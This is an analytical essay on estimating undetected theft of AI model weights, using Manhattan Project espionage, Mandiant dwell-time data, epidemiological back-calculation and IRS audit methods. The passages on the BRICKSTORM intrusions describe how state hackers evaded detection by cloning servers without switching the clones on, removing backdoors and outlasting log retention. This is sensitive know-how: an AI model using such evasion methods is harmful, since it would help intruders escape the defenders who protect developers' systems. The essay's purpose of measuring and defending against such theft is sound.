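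The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is a rare case in which archives later revealed much of the spying that the authorities had missed. In *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, Klehr and Haynes (2019) count at least four Soviet spies at Los Alamos, the project's bomb laboratory in New Mexico.

| Spy | Passed secrets from Los Alamos | Authorities identified the spy | Public learned the name |
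|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | 1945 | Summer 1949 | February 1950 |
| David Greenglass | 1945 | June 1950 | June 1950 |
| Theodore Hall | From late 1944 | 1949 | 1995 |
| Oscar Seborer | Between 1944 and 1946 | 1954–55 | 2019 |

A count of Los Alamos spies based on newspapers would have been zero at the end of 1948, two at the end of 1950 and still two in 1994. The FBI's count would have been three by the end of 1950 and four by the end of 1955. The public count was therefore half the government's for nearly forty years.

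Hall's case shows how a noticed theft can stay secret. Hall, a young physicist, went to New York in October 1944 to find a Soviet agent to give information to, according to the history site Bunk. Cathcart (1996), *Secret messages that unmasked Stalin's spies*, reports that a clerk at the Soviet consulate sent Moscow a coded cable containing Hall's real name the following month. American codebreakers identified Hall from such cables in 1949, The Nation reports. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but prosecutors never brought charges. Former intelligence officials told The Moscow Times, in *US Files Reveal Extent of Soviet Infiltration*, that the government was unwilling to reveal that it had read the cables. The Soviets already knew from an agent inside the codebreaking centre, but the secrecy kept the American public from finding out until decades later.

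Seborer escaped notice for longer. The Army sent Seborer, a soldier with training in electrical engineering, to Los Alamos in 1944. Security reviews from 1949 onwards found links to communists but no sign of spying, and Seborer sailed for Europe in July 1951. The FBI got its first clue in November 1954, when an informant inside the American Communist Party heard a colleague spell out Seborer's name. A fuller account followed in 1955, but the bureau did not investigate fully because asking questions might have exposed the informant. It released the relevant pages in 2011 among tens of thousands of others, and Klehr and Haynes published the story in 2019.

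The laboratory's own security caught none of the four. Decrypted cables gave away Fuchs and Hall, Fuchs's courier led the FBI to Greenglass, and an informant revealed Seborer. Outside tips could therefore greatly affect the probability that a theft is noticed. But an intelligence agency that learned of a weight theft from a secret source might hesitate to warn the developer, leaving the theft unnoticed.

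How long the authorities took to notice the spying depends on which event is counted. They soon noticed that a foreign state was stealing from the Manhattan Project, but took at least four years to notice a particular spy at its most sensitive laboratory. They knew during the war that Soviet intelligence was after atomic secrets. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of Arthur Adams, a Soviet officer, and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge, another of the project's sites. Klehr and Haynes describe in *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* how the FBI and Army intelligence also identified one of Adams's sources, the chemist Clarence Hiskey, years before any public disclosure.

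None of the four Los Alamos spies was identified within three years, which is about as long as frontier developers have held weights worth stealing. If the four cases are treated as independent, they are still compatible with a chance as high as 53% of identifying a spy within three years, since at that value there would be a 5% chance of missing all four. People study Los Alamos because its security failed so badly, which makes it look worse than a typical secret project. But the four are only the spies who were eventually found, and any who were never found would make the record worse.

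### What the decrypted cables revealed

Venona, an American codebreaking project that ran from 1943 to 1980, decrypted the cables that exposed Fuchs and Hall. The Soviet code should have been unbreakable, but its makers reused some pages of the random numbers that protected the messages. Analysts translated about 3,000 messages.

In *Venona*, Haynes and Klehr (2017) counted 349 American citizens, immigrants and permanent residents in the decrypted Soviet cables who had a covert relationship with Soviet intelligence. Their list gives real names for 171 and only cover names for the other 178. Several agencies with access to the spies' own communications therefore failed to identify about half of the known contacts in 37 years of work.

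The list is incomplete. According to the National Security Agency's *Venona Story*, the codebreakers could read 49% of the KGB's messages from New York to Moscow in 1944, but only 15% of those from 1943 and 1.8% of those from 1942. They could read 1.5% of the messages from the KGB's Washington office in 1945. These differences are due to the codes, not the amount of spying. The project never decrypted the cable that described Seborer's group. Most of the unidentified cover names in the New York traffic appear three times or fewer, which suggests that spies who rarely contacted Moscow were more likely to stay anonymous.

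The figure of 349 could also be too high for some purposes. A covert relationship did not always mean handing over secrets, and the KGB sometimes reused a cover name for a different person. According to a chapter hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, some of the official identifications are also unreliable. The identified share is more useful than the total for estimating weight theft, because it shows that even a government reading its opponent's messages may know that a source exists and never learn who it was.

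### How far an AI developer resembles Los Alamos

The atomic spies stole knowledge, which a person can memorize. A spy could also memorize an AI developer's research secrets, but not its weights. In this respect, Los Alamos is a better guide to thefts of AI research secrets than to thefts of weights, and applying its record directly to weights would make c too high.

However, a state has more reason to steal model weights than bomb designs. The Soviet Union needed years of work and a large industry to turn stolen designs into a bomb. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), points out that a stolen weight file gives its holder a capability that can be used at once. The state also needs to succeed only once.

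Developers also have to keep a commercial model running day and night for customers, which limits how far they can isolate it, whereas Los Alamos could lock a drawing in a safe. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection, each of which can add copies: training, research, internal use, the public service and installations run by other organisations. Holding weights on only a few systems loses its advantage if one copy sits somewhere less secure, and RAND's experts gave a standard state operation a more than 80% chance of finding and exploiting such copies at an ordinary company.

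Lisa Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force that wants American developers to be able to reach SL5, said in *Security* that researchers at AI companies sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, though she expected the practice to decline. She argued that AI companies could not simply copy the rules of secret government facilities, because security clearances take too long, many key engineers are not US citizens, and strict limits on sharing information would slow research too much.

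Los Alamos had fences, vetting and wartime secrecy that AI companies lack, and at least four people still got its secrets out. This should raise an estimate of w, at least for theft by insiders. It is weaker evidence about hacking, which did not exist in 1945 and leaves traces on computer systems that a conversation with a courier would not.

### What insiders' and officials' claims are worth

Claims by people who might know are hard to ignore when other data are so thin, but the case of the atomic spies shows that such people may also have a motive to mislead. In the early 1990s, former officers of the KGB, the service that had run the spies, published memoirs describing an unidentified spy at Los Alamos called "Perseus". Klehr and Haynes conclude that Perseus was invented to protect Hall, who was still alive and had not yet been exposed. There was another unidentified spy, Seborer, but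 the memoirs gave no help in finding him.

The claim that did expose Seborer came from Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had passed messages between the Seborers and Soviet intelligence. Needleman privately told someone he believed was a comrade, gained nothing from it and was visibly worried about having talked. An FBI microphone recorded one of the conversations, and notes from KGB archives later matched the story. This testimony was strong because Needleman was in a position to know, had no motive to invent the story and was confirmed by independent evidence.

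Few statements about AI companies come close to that standard. The most informative comes from the national security experts whom RAND interviewed, many of whom said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never been made public. They had access to classified cases and their claim covers all targets, so it is good evidence that elite state operations are unlikely to become public. It is not evidence that anyone has stolen weights, because the experts could have said the same if no state had ever tried to steal them.

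Wray also had access to the case files, but an FBI director has an interest in showing Congress and the public how large the threat is. The count of investigations is evidence of many attempts across the economy, but it includes no separate figure for AI. Andreessen's claim that China copies American AI research every night was an assumption, and he did not say he had access to any inside information.

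Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. She based this on dealings with the companies, and later assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic broadly agree. She leads a campaign for better security, so she has a reason to stress weaknesses. Her estimate is about how vulnerable the companies are, so it would be a mistake to count it as evidence of a theft and then use the same vulnerability again when choosing w.

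The specialists consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked a national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage of AI as the most important item on their agenda. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers, and the paper discloses that the company could profit from its recommendations. Independent reviewers checked the paper for bias from this commercial interest. The paper also shares contributors with the two RAND studies. Nevo helped write all three, and Dan Lahav, an Irregular co-founder, also worked on the 2024 RAND study, so agreement among the three papers is closer to one informed opinion than to three.

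Developers have the best access, since they hold the logs, and the strongest reason to reassure people. Anthropic's admission that its protections do not cover the most capable state hackers is credible because it is embarrassing, although a company that wants government help with security may benefit from saying so. A company's bare statement that it has found no sign of theft is much weaker evidence, because the company would say the same after a theft it had missed. The statement would be stronger evidence if the company also said which systems it had searched and how far back its records went.

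## What dwell-time figures say about thefts never found

Any count of known intrusions needs a correction for the ones nobody has found. Security firms publish figures on dwell time, the number of days an intruder spends in a victim's systems before someone discovers the intrusion. These figures can't supply the correction on their own, because only discovered intrusions have a dwell time. A typical dwell time of a few weeks therefore doesn't show that a developer would by now have noticed any theft from last year.

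### The current figures

The most widely quoted figures come from Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that companies hire to investigate break-ins. Its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers more than 500,000 hours of the firm's own investigations of targeted attacks in 2025. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* adds median dwell times grouped by who raised the alarm.

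| Intrusions covered | Dwell time | Type of average |
|---|---|---|
| All Mandiant investigations, 2025 | 14 days | Median |
| Victim found the intrusion itself | About 9 days | Median |
| Outsider told the victim | 25 days | Median |
| Cyber espionage | 122 days | Median |
| North Koreans hired as IT workers under false identities | 122 days | Median |
| BRICKSTORM intrusions | 393 days | Mean |

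Help Net Security also gives 11 days as the 2024 figure for cases where an outsider alerted the victim, which would mean this delay more than doubled in a year. That figure looks like a mistake, because *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives 26 days for those cases and 11 days for all cases together.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to a frontier developer. BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder come back. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes how hackers with suspected links to China used it against American technology companies, law firms and business service providers, installing it on network appliances that cannot run ordinary security software. In multiple cases they logged in to internal code stores with valid credentials and downloaded whole repositories. The hackers stayed for 393 days on average. This was often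 longer than the victims kept their logs, and in those cases investigators could not work out how the hackers had got in.

A mean and a median are not directly comparable, because a few very long cases can raise the mean a lot. If the BRICKSTORM dwell times followed an exponential distribution, in which the chance of discovery is the same every day, their median would be about 272 days, still more than twice the median for espionage as a whole.

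All these figures describe Mandiant's clients, so they include an intrusion only if somebody found it and the victim then called in Mandiant. Companies with strong security teams presumably deal with many short intrusions themselves, which would make the published median too high for them. The figures also leave out companies that never notice an intruder, which biases the median downward.

In 2025, victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in 14%, usually to demand money. A state that wants to keep its copy of a model secret will not tell the victim. Outsiders often recognise a victim because the attacker has used the same servers against somebody else. Yoder and colleagues found no reuse of control domains between BRICKSTORM victims, so discovering one intrusion helped investigators less in finding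 the next.

### Right truncation

Suppose spies enter two companies on the same day in January. One company finds its spy in March, and the other takes four years. A report published at the end of the first year includes only the first case, with a dwell time of two months. Statisticians call this right truncation. The data contain only cases discovered before a cut-off date, so they leave out long delays.

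Epidemiologists had the same problem early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when they needed to know how long patients took to move from one stage of the disease to the next. *Challenges in control of Covid-19* (2020) explains that short delays are over-represented towards the end of the sampling period, and that exponential growth in cases makes this worse. Its estimates therefore correct for both effects.

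The effect on dwell times can be large. If intrusions begin at a steady rate over three years, all are eventually discovered, and the true mean time to discovery is 393 days, victims will have found about 66% of them by the end of the three years. The average dwell time of those found will be about 230 days.

Such data would look almost the same if discovery were much slower. If the true mean dwell time were several decades, the few intrusions found within the three years would still average just under one year, because none of them could have lasted longer than three. Frontier developers have held valuable weights for only about three years, so a short average dwell time at these companies would be compatible with almost any speed of discovery.

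M-Trends groups cases by the year of the investigation, not the year the intruder got in, which changes the form of the bias. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) calls the result a "backward" distribution. It avoids right truncation in the strict sense, but it can be too short when an epidemic is growing and too long when it is shrinking. Similarly, when intrusions are becoming more common, recent ones outnumber old ones, and short dwell times are again over-represented. If BRICKSTORM-type intrusions had grown by half every year for a long time, an observed mean dwell time of 393 days would correspond to a true mean of about 700.

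Nobody has published that growth rate, so 700 is only an illustration. The 393-day average is probably too low, because it leaves out victims that had not found the backdoor by September 2025, when Google published the figure. Those victims include the ones where the intruders stayed longest.

### What a falling median can mean

Mandiant's median dwell time fell from 416 days in 2011 to 24 days in 2020, according to Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate* (2021). It reached 10 days in 2023 before rising again. Better detection could explain the fall, but so could a growing share of attackers who wanted their victims to notice them.

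Ransomware gangs lock a company's files and demand payment, so they reveal themselves once they are ready. Between 2019 and 2020, ransomware rose from 14% to 25% of Mandiant's investigations, while the median dwell time across all investigations fell from 56 days to 24. The 2020 median was 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for everything else, so the 45-day figure is the one to use for intruders who try to stay hidden.

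The changing mix probably explains only part of that fall. If the median had been 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for other intrusions in both years, with dwell times in each group distributed exponentially, raising the ransomware share from 14% to 25% would have lowered the overall median from about 35 days to 27. The actual fall was four times as large. Victims must have found some kinds of intrusion faster, or the mix must also have changed among the cases that did not involve ransomware.

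Median dwell time can also fall because attackers work faster. In 2023 it fell from 16 days to 10 as ransomware rose from 18% of investigations to 23%, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant* (2024). Mandiant credited better detection and better communication between victims and outsiders, but acknowledged that ransom notes could have contributed. The median for ransomware alone fell from nine days to five, which a Mandiant manager attributed to criminals trying to finish before defenders caught them.

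A rising median is just as ambiguous. Median dwell time rose from 11 days to 14 in 2025, as espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of the attacker groups that Mandiant observed. There may have been more spying, or investigators may have got better at finding it. Google released a tool that scans for BRICKSTORM, and several companies found the backdoor by scanning their backups. Each year-old intrusion found this way raises the median, even though detection has improved.

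### The never-caught share

Some intruders might escape discovery however long anyone waited. Let c be their share of all intrusions (the letter stood for the chance of copying the weights in the earlier formula for the theft rate). Let F(t) be the chance that an intrusion of the discoverable kind comes to light within a time t. Then

P(found by time t) = (1 − c)F(t).

If F is exponential with a mean of 393 days, then F(t) = 1 − exp(−t/393), where t is in days. After two years, F is 0.84. The table shows the share of intrusions found for three values of c.

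| Never-caught share (c) | Found after one year | Found after two years | Found after three years | Mean dwell time of all cases ever found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 84% | 94% | 393 days |
| 0.5 | 30% | 42% | 47% | 393 days |
| 0.8 | 12% | 17% | 19% | 393 days |

Victims find 84% of intrusions within two years in the first row and 17% in the last, yet the dwell times look the same because c cancels. Among cases found by time t, the fraction found by some earlier time s is (1 − c)F(s) divided by (1 − c)F(t), which is F(s)/F(t). Therefore c cannot be estimated from dwell-time data, even if the data are perfectly accurate and cover every intrusion ever discovered.

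Medical statisticians use the same formula when a treatment cures some patients and only delays relapse in others. They can estimate the cured share because they know how many patients were treated. The equivalent here would be the total number of intrusions, which is unknown and has to be estimated from outside information, such as a comparison of independent lists of intrusions.

The upper limit on the theft rate that can be inferred from the absence of confirmed thefts depends heavily on c. If thefts of weights occurred evenly over three years and came to light as in this model, the notice probability n would average 0.66 with c at 0 and 0.13 with c at 0.8. If half of noticed thefts become public and outsiders reveal none on their own, the upper limit over 15 developer-years is 0.6 thefts per developer-year with c at 0 and 3 with c at 0.8. An estimator who takes F from M-Trends and ignores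 c is in effect assuming that c is 0.

Intrusions that are never caught are hard to tell apart from those caught very late. Some of the atomic spies stayed unknown to the public for half a century or more, and anyone who had fitted a curve to the first ten years of discoveries would have counted them as never caught. The difference hardly matters for estimating how many thefts are still unnoticed today, but it matters more for predicting how many will come to light by 2040.

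The exponential curve is also a simplification. Victims of a hacking campaign tend to discover it in bursts, because a security firm publishes a way to recognise the malware and many victims look for it at once. A curve with such a jump would change the percentages in the table, but c would still cancel.

### Back-calculation from AIDS diagnoses

Epidemiologists have long had to count infections that nobody had noticed. HIV, the virus that causes AIDS, can cause no obvious symptoms for years. *Modeling methods for estimating HIV incidence* (Sun, Nishiura and Xiao, 2020) puts the median length of this stage at 8 to 11 years without treatment. Each year's AIDS diagnoses therefore came from infections spread over many earlier years, and most infected people were not yet in the statistics.

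Statisticians developed a method called back-calculation to recover the earlier infections. Let Dᵢ be the expected number of diagnoses in year i, Iⱼ the number of infections in year j, and fₖ the share of infections that lead to a diagnosis k years later. Then

Dᵢ = I₁fᵢ₋₁ + I₂fᵢ₋₂ + … + Iᵢf₀.

Health authorities know the diagnoses. If they also know the delays, they can solve for the infections, including those that nobody has diagnosed yet.

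Suppose, for example, that victims find 20% of intrusions in the year they begin and another 30% in the following year. Investigators record two discoveries in the first year and seven in the second. The two discoveries are 20% of the first year's intrusions, so there were ten. Victims find three of those ten in the second year, so the other four discoveries that year are of new intrusions. Those four are 20% of the second year's intrusions, so there were twenty. In total, there were thirty intrusions, of which victims have found nine.

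If the true shares are instead 10% and 15%, the same nine discoveries imply sixty intrusions. When half of all intrusions are never caught, every fₖ is halved and the estimate doubles. The nine discoveries cannot show which set of shares is right.

AIDS researchers could avoid this problem because they could measure the delays separately, by following patients whose infection dates they knew or could estimate closely. Almost everyone with untreated HIV also eventually developed AIDS, so few cases were never detected. *Extending Bayesian back-calculation to estimate age and time specific HIV incidence* (Brizzi, Birrell and colleagues, 2019) still takes its estimates of how fast the disease progresses from outside studies when it applies the method to England and Wales. *Estimates of the HIV undiagnosed population in Belgium reveals higher prevalence* similarly assumes a median of ten years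 from infection to diagnosis for people diagnosed with AIDS.

However, Sun and colleagues report criticism that the method's results depend strongly on the assumed delay. In the 1990s, new drugs lengthened the time from infection to AIDS, so the old delay distribution no longer applied. A developer's monitoring changes faster than AIDS treatment did. A delay measured in 2023 may be a poor guide to thefts in 2026, because both the developer's security and the attackers' methods have changed since.

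Back-calculation is also least reliable for recent infections, because few of them have been diagnosed yet. The uncertainty is greatest when the epidemic is new, and frontier developers' whole period of exposure to weight theft is similarly recent.

Doctors later found a more direct way to date infections. HIV gradually destroys immune cells called CD4 cells, so a patient's CD4 count at diagnosis gives a rough idea of how long ago the infection began. Investigators can similarly use file dates and logs to date a break-in, but the intruder can tamper with them. Mandiant has seen hackers disguise changes to files and clear system logs.

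Weight theft has no equivalent of the patient groups with known infection dates, though a developer could stage harmless imitation thefts to measure how often and how fast it notices. Back-calculation also needs discoveries to work from, and no state theft is on record, so its best estimate is zero. Its upper limit is the one from the rule of three, with n in place of p for a developer that uses its own private record.

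### Thieves who copy and leave

Dwell time measures how long an intruder is in a network, but a thief can leave the network and still have the weights. Once the thief has left, there is no more suspicious traffic to notice. The remaining evidence is in logs and backups, which companies delete on a schedule. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs.

If a thief spends 30 days copying the weights and then leaves, the last trace disappears from 90-day logs 120 days after the theft began. If the developer has a 1 in 393 chance of discovering the theft on each of those days, it has a 26% chance of noticing before the evidence runs out. After that, discovery depends on backups or an outside tip. Without either, c would be 0.74, so a never-caught share near 0.8 does not require an exceptionally skilled thief. Keeping logs for a year would raise the chance of noticing to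 63%. Both percentages are high estimates, because they assume that the daily chance stays the same after the thief has left.

Some of the BRICKSTORM hackers removed their backdoor. Yoder and colleagues report several cases where it was no longer on the affected systems and investigators found it only in old backup images. Investigators can therefore still discover an intrusion after the backdoor is gone, but these victims had suitable backups and a reason to search them.

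Copying may leave little evidence. In at least two BRICKSTORM intrusions, the hackers cloned the virtual machines of important servers and never switched the clones on, so the security software inside them did not run. Yoder and colleagues published a log extract in which the clone existed for less than half an hour and the whole operation took up five entries. A company would have to keep and read those entries to know that anything had happened.

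A state that also wants the next model has a reason to stay in the developer's network, but staying through several models gives the developer many more chances to notice. It is unclear whether a spy service would prefer to stay or to copy the weights and leave. The BRICKSTORM hackers mostly stayed in the intrusions that victims found, but a thief who copied and left would be less likely to be found.

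A company that finds an intruder may still not learn whether anything was stolen. Mandiant warns that wiped logs can make it nearly impossible to reconstruct what was taken and when, so companies may have to assume the worst. An estimate should assign each such break-in a probability of theft, because counting it as zero or one would hide the uncertainty.

### Records that would narrow the range

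Industry median dwell times cover intrusions into everything from office laptops to payroll servers. A developer could produce more useful figures by listing every known intrusion into the systems that store, train or run its models. For each one, the list would need the dates of the earliest trace, the intruder's last activity and the discovery, as well as the source of the alarm. It should also record whether the logs went back far enough to show the initial break-in. If they did not, the recorded dwell time is only a minimum.

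Such a list would give a better F for the relevant systems. It could not give c, for the reason already explained, but how long the developer keeps its logs would put some limits on c. In *M-Trends 2026*, Kutscher (2026) advises companies to keep logs well beyond 90 days and to send copies from network devices to central storage, where an intruder cannot easily delete them.

Keeping logs for longer also lets a developer search them for old thefts when a security firm publishes the signs of a previously unknown campaign. Suppose a developer starts with a 30% probability that someone stole its weights in the past three years, with every date equally likely, and that a search would reveal 70% of thefts for which the logs still exist. If the search finds nothing, the probability should fall to 11% if the logs cover all three years, but only to 29% if they cover just the last 90 days.

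## Audits, surveys and other methods for counting hidden crimes

Records of discovered intrusions can't show how many others went undetected, so estimating that number requires other evidence. Criminologists have the same problem with crime statistics. Biderman and Reiss (1967), in *On Exploring the "Dark Figure" of Crime*, used the term "dark figure" for occurrences that count as crimes by some criteria but do not appear in official statistics. A weight theft belongs to the dark figure if the developer never notices it, or notices it and tells nobody.

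Methods for estimating the dark figure differ in who has to know about the crime.

| Method | What it needs | Use for quiet weight theft |
|---|---|---|
| Victim survey | A victim who knows of the crime and will tell an interviewer | Counts only thefts that developers noticed |
| Offender survey | An offender who is willing to admit the crime | Practically none |
| Random audit | An inspector who can find traces of the crime | Possible while traces last |
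| Detection controlled estimation | Many audits by inspectors of differing skill | Possible for intrusions, but known thefts are too few |
| Detection shock | A sudden rise in scrutiny of some targets but not others | Possible if such an event occurs |

### Surveys of victims and offenders

The United States has surveyed crime victims since 1973. The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs describes a sample of nearly 132,000 people. Interviewers questioned them twice a year for three years about crimes they had suffered in the previous six months, including burglary, assault and car theft. Victims also said whether they had reported the crimes to the police, so the survey gives a direct estimate of part of the dark figure (crimes missing from official records).

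Victim surveys work for burglary because people usually know when someone has broken into their home. A criminology textbook on Pressbooks lists reasons crimes go unreported, such as fear of retaliation and distrust of the police. A confidential interview can overcome both of these, but not the first reason on the list, that "the victim may not know a crime occurred".

A confidential survey of AI developers could count thefts that they had noticed but not disclosed. If every developer answered truthfully, whoever ran the survey could set the disclosure probability to 1. The survey would still miss thefts that the developers had not noticed.

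Surveys of businesses can count only the cyberattacks that the businesses noticed. The British government's annual Cyber Security Breaches Survey, for example, covers breaches and attacks that organisations have identified in the past 12 months. Two companies with the same number of intruders can report different numbers if one monitors its systems better. Large businesses report more breaches than small ones, perhaps because criminals attack them more often or because they have staff looking for intruders. The survey can't separate these explanations. A company that improves its monitoring may report more breaches the following year even if attacks have become rarer.

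Senger (1986), in *Darkened Figures of Criminology*, lists self-reported crime and victim studies as sources on the dark figure, the amount of crime that goes unrecorded. Many teenagers will admit to shoplifting if researchers ask them anonymously. Self-reports are unlikely to work for weight theft by states, because the offenders are a few intelligence services with strong reasons to lie. For the atomic spies, the closest equivalent to an offender survey was the set of Soviet cables that American codebreakers decrypted.

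### Random audits

Tax authorities can't rely on surveys either, so they audit. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority, mostly audits returns that look suspicious. The results of those audits don't represent taxpayers in general, so the IRS also audits a random sample. The Congressional Research Service (2023) put the sample at about 13,000 taxpayers and noted that random selection provides information on both honest taxpayers and evaders whom the IRS might struggle to identify with its usual tools.

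The IRS uses the audits in its official estimate of the "tax gap", the difference between the tax people owe and the tax they pay on time. According to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office, the gap averaged $496 billion a year for 2014 to 2016, or 15% of all tax owed. The gap includes honest mistakes as well as evasion. For individual income tax, IRS statisticians scale up the examiners' findings from the sample to the whole population and add an estimate of what the examiners missed.

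The examiners' findings alone imply that individuals under-reported $145 billion of tax a year. The correction raises this to $278 billion, so nearly half of the official estimate is tax that no examiner found. For people who run their own businesses, the correction raises the figure from $34 billion to $80 billion.

Feinstein (1991), in *An Econometric Analysis of Income Tax Evasion and Its Detection*, describes a 1976 experiment that gave direct evidence that tax examiners miss a lot of evasion. After the standard audit, examiners with access to additional information records rechecked some of the same returns and found considerable further evasion. From this and other special studies, the IRS calculated how much to multiply its findings for each type of income and deduction, with multipliers ranging from 1.0 to 3.28.

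Even a careful audit can miss nearly all of a well-resourced offender's crimes. Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues (2025), in *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution*, studied 105,167 random audits for the tax years 2006 to 2013. Examiners found that people had under-reported about 4% to 5% of their income across most of the distribution, but less than 1% among the richest 0.01%. The lower figure may reflect undetected evasion rather than greater honesty. When Guyton and colleagues looked at taxpayers who had disclosed hidden offshore accounts during separate enforcement campaigns, they found that the random audits had rarely detected offshore evasion even when it was taking place.

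The audits also missed most evasion through private businesses whose profits are taxed as the owners' personal income. When a small programme audited one type of these businesses directly, it found that they under-reported about 20% of their net income, five times the rate the personal audits had found for all such businesses. Adding estimates for both kinds of missed evasion raised total unreported income by only 11% to 29%, but it raised the top 1%'s share of unreported income by between 9 and 33 percentage points.

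Guyton and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which taxpayers can pay a fixed cost to make detection less likely, which is worthwhile only for people with a lot to hide. States that steal weights are in the same position, because the stolen model may be worth far more than it costs to hide the theft. A forensic review would therefore probably miss their thefts more often than anyone else's. Guyton and colleagues stress that the failures came from the audit procedures of that period and are not necessarily inherent in random audits, so better procedures might have caught more.

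For weight theft, the equivalent of a random audit is a deep forensic review, in which investigators search a developer's logs, backups and storage systems for signs of past copying. Random selection matters because developers that volunteer may have unusually good security, and those that request a review may already suspect a theft. With only about five frontier developers, investigators could visit all of them and choose at random which systems and months to examine.

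A review that finds no theft would be much more informative than the absence of public cases. If reviews covering T developer-years find nothing, and each theft that took place had a chance s of being found, the 95% upper limit on the theft rate is 3/(Ts). This is the formula used for the public record, with s replacing the probability that a theft becomes public. If T is 15 and s is 0.5, the limit is 0.4 thefts per developer-year. With only the public record as evidence, and one theft in twenty becoming public, the limit is ten times higher. But if reviews have only a 10% chance of finding a theft by a skilled state, the limit for such thefts is 2 per developer-year.

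Estimates based on tax audits can also take years to appear. The IRS published its estimate for 2014 to 2016 in October 2022. Johnson's *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* points out that the agency's latest projection, a $696 billion gap for 2022, still draws on those audits. An update due in autumn 2025 was still missing in mid-November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest*. Tax records last for years, but a developer may delete the relevant logs within months.

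### Detection controlled estimation

The IRS uses a method from *Detection Controlled Estimation* (Feinstein, 1990) to estimate what its examiners missed. The method relies on the fact that some examiners find much more than others in comparable cases.

The model has one equation for the violation and another for its detection. For case i, let vᵢ be the probability that a violation took place and sᵢ the probability that the inspector finds it if it did. In the simplest version, the two are independent and inspectors never report a violation that did not happen. The chance of a finding is then

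P(found) = vᵢsᵢ,

and the chance of no finding is

P(not found) = (1 − vᵢ) + vᵢ(1 − sᵢ) = 1 − vᵢsᵢ.

The second expression combines innocent cases with violations that the inspector missed, which look identical in the data.

Each probability depends on observable features. One common choice is vᵢ = Φ(xᵢβ) and sᵢ = Φ(zᵢγ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. The features in xᵢ describe the target, and those in zᵢ describe the inspector and the search. The weights β and γ measure how much each feature matters. The statistician chooses them to maximise the log-likelihood, which measures how well the model fits the observed results:

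log L = Σ(found) log(vᵢsᵢ) + Σ(not found) log(1 − vᵢsᵢ).

In the 1991 paper, Feinstein also allowed for partial detection. An examiner who finds $1,000 of hidden income may have found all there was, or half of $2,000, or a tenth of $10,000, and the likelihood adds up the probabilities of all these cases. A forensic investigator could similarly find one stolen model and miss two others.

The data only show the product of two probabilities, the probability that a target is guilty and the probability that inspectors catch a guilty target. If inspectors find violations in 3% of cases, perhaps 6% of targets are guilty and inspectors catch half of them, or perhaps 30% are guilty and inspectors catch a tenth. Feinstein gives an example in which both probabilities are exponential functions, with average levels v₀ and s₀. No amount of data can then separate v₀ from s₀. Other functions allow separate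 estimates in principle, but these depend on the assumed shape of the curves.

A variable that affects only the probability of an intrusion, or only the probability of detecting one, helps to estimate the two separately. Suppose two investigators each review 500 randomly assigned systems, and one finds intrusions in 6% of them and the other in 3%. Random assignment means that the true rate should be about the same in both groups, so the second investigator is about half as likely to detect an intrusion as the first. The true rate is 6% if the first investigator finds every intrusion, but 12% if the first finds only half. Estimating the true rate therefore still requires an assumption about what share of intrusions the first investigator finds.

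The IRS makes that assumption by estimating what a hypothetical "best" examiner would have found. Feinstein's data covered 43 examiners in each of two years, all of whom had audited at least 15 returns in the sample. The average examiner detected about half of all evasion, which implied a multiplier of 1.94 for 1982 and 1.96 for 1985. The best examiners detected from about 75% to over 90%, depending on the version of the model.

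These results have some independent support. Feinstein's method put the 1987 tax gap at $83.7 billion, close to the $84.9 billion the IRS had estimated using multipliers based mostly on the 1976 re-examinations. But the model implied that examiners were slightly worse at detecting overstated deductions than hidden income, even though deductions leave a paper trail. Feinstein found this troubling and warned against relying on the absolute detection rates.

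IRS officials told GAO that they did not know whether the correction was too high or too low. It would be too low if all examiners miss the same violations, and too high if the examiners who find the most are reporting violations that did not happen. In a trial on returns with income above $30 million, specialists in wealthy taxpayers generally identified different potential problems than ordinary examiners did, so the best ordinary examiner is a poor benchmark for sophisticated evasion. Officials said the IRS can't check the correction by auditing the same taxpayer twice. According to GAO, the IRS reported in July 2025 that it was working on a new method.

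Developers have an advantage here because two teams can examine copies of the same logs without knowing each other's results. The overlap between their findings would also make it possible to estimate the total number of thefts from incomplete lists.

Variables that affect only the crime or only its detection are harder to find for weight theft than for tax evasion. Security spending is unsuitable because it makes theft less likely and detection more likely. The identity of a randomly assigned investigator affects only detection, as does how long a developer keeps its logs, provided that storage costs determine this and thieves don't take it into account. The release of a free open-weight model that matches a developer's closed model would reduce the incentive to steal the closed model without changing how well the developer monitors it.

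The bigger obstacle is that there are too few cases. The IRS method generally needs examiners who have each audited at least 15 returns with the same kind of income. GAO reports that cutting the random sample from about 14,200 returns in 2015 to about 4,000 may cause problems. If investigators find no weight thefts at all, the log-likelihood is highest when vᵢsᵢ is zero everywhere, and the data don't show how much of that result is due to missed thefts. The method could be useful for a more common event, such as unauthorised access to the servers around the weights, since a large developer has thousands of systems to sample.

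An honest estimate of undetected weight theft would also be a wide range. The IRS publishes no margin of error for the tax gap, but GAO's *Tax Fraud* (2026) gives a range of $116 billion to $304 billion a year for deliberate fraud alone. GAO simulated this range using data on proven fraud, detected potential fraud and undetected potential fraud. The top is 2.6 times the bottom, even though GAO had years of data on a crime that investigators regularly catch.

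### When scrutiny suddenly increases

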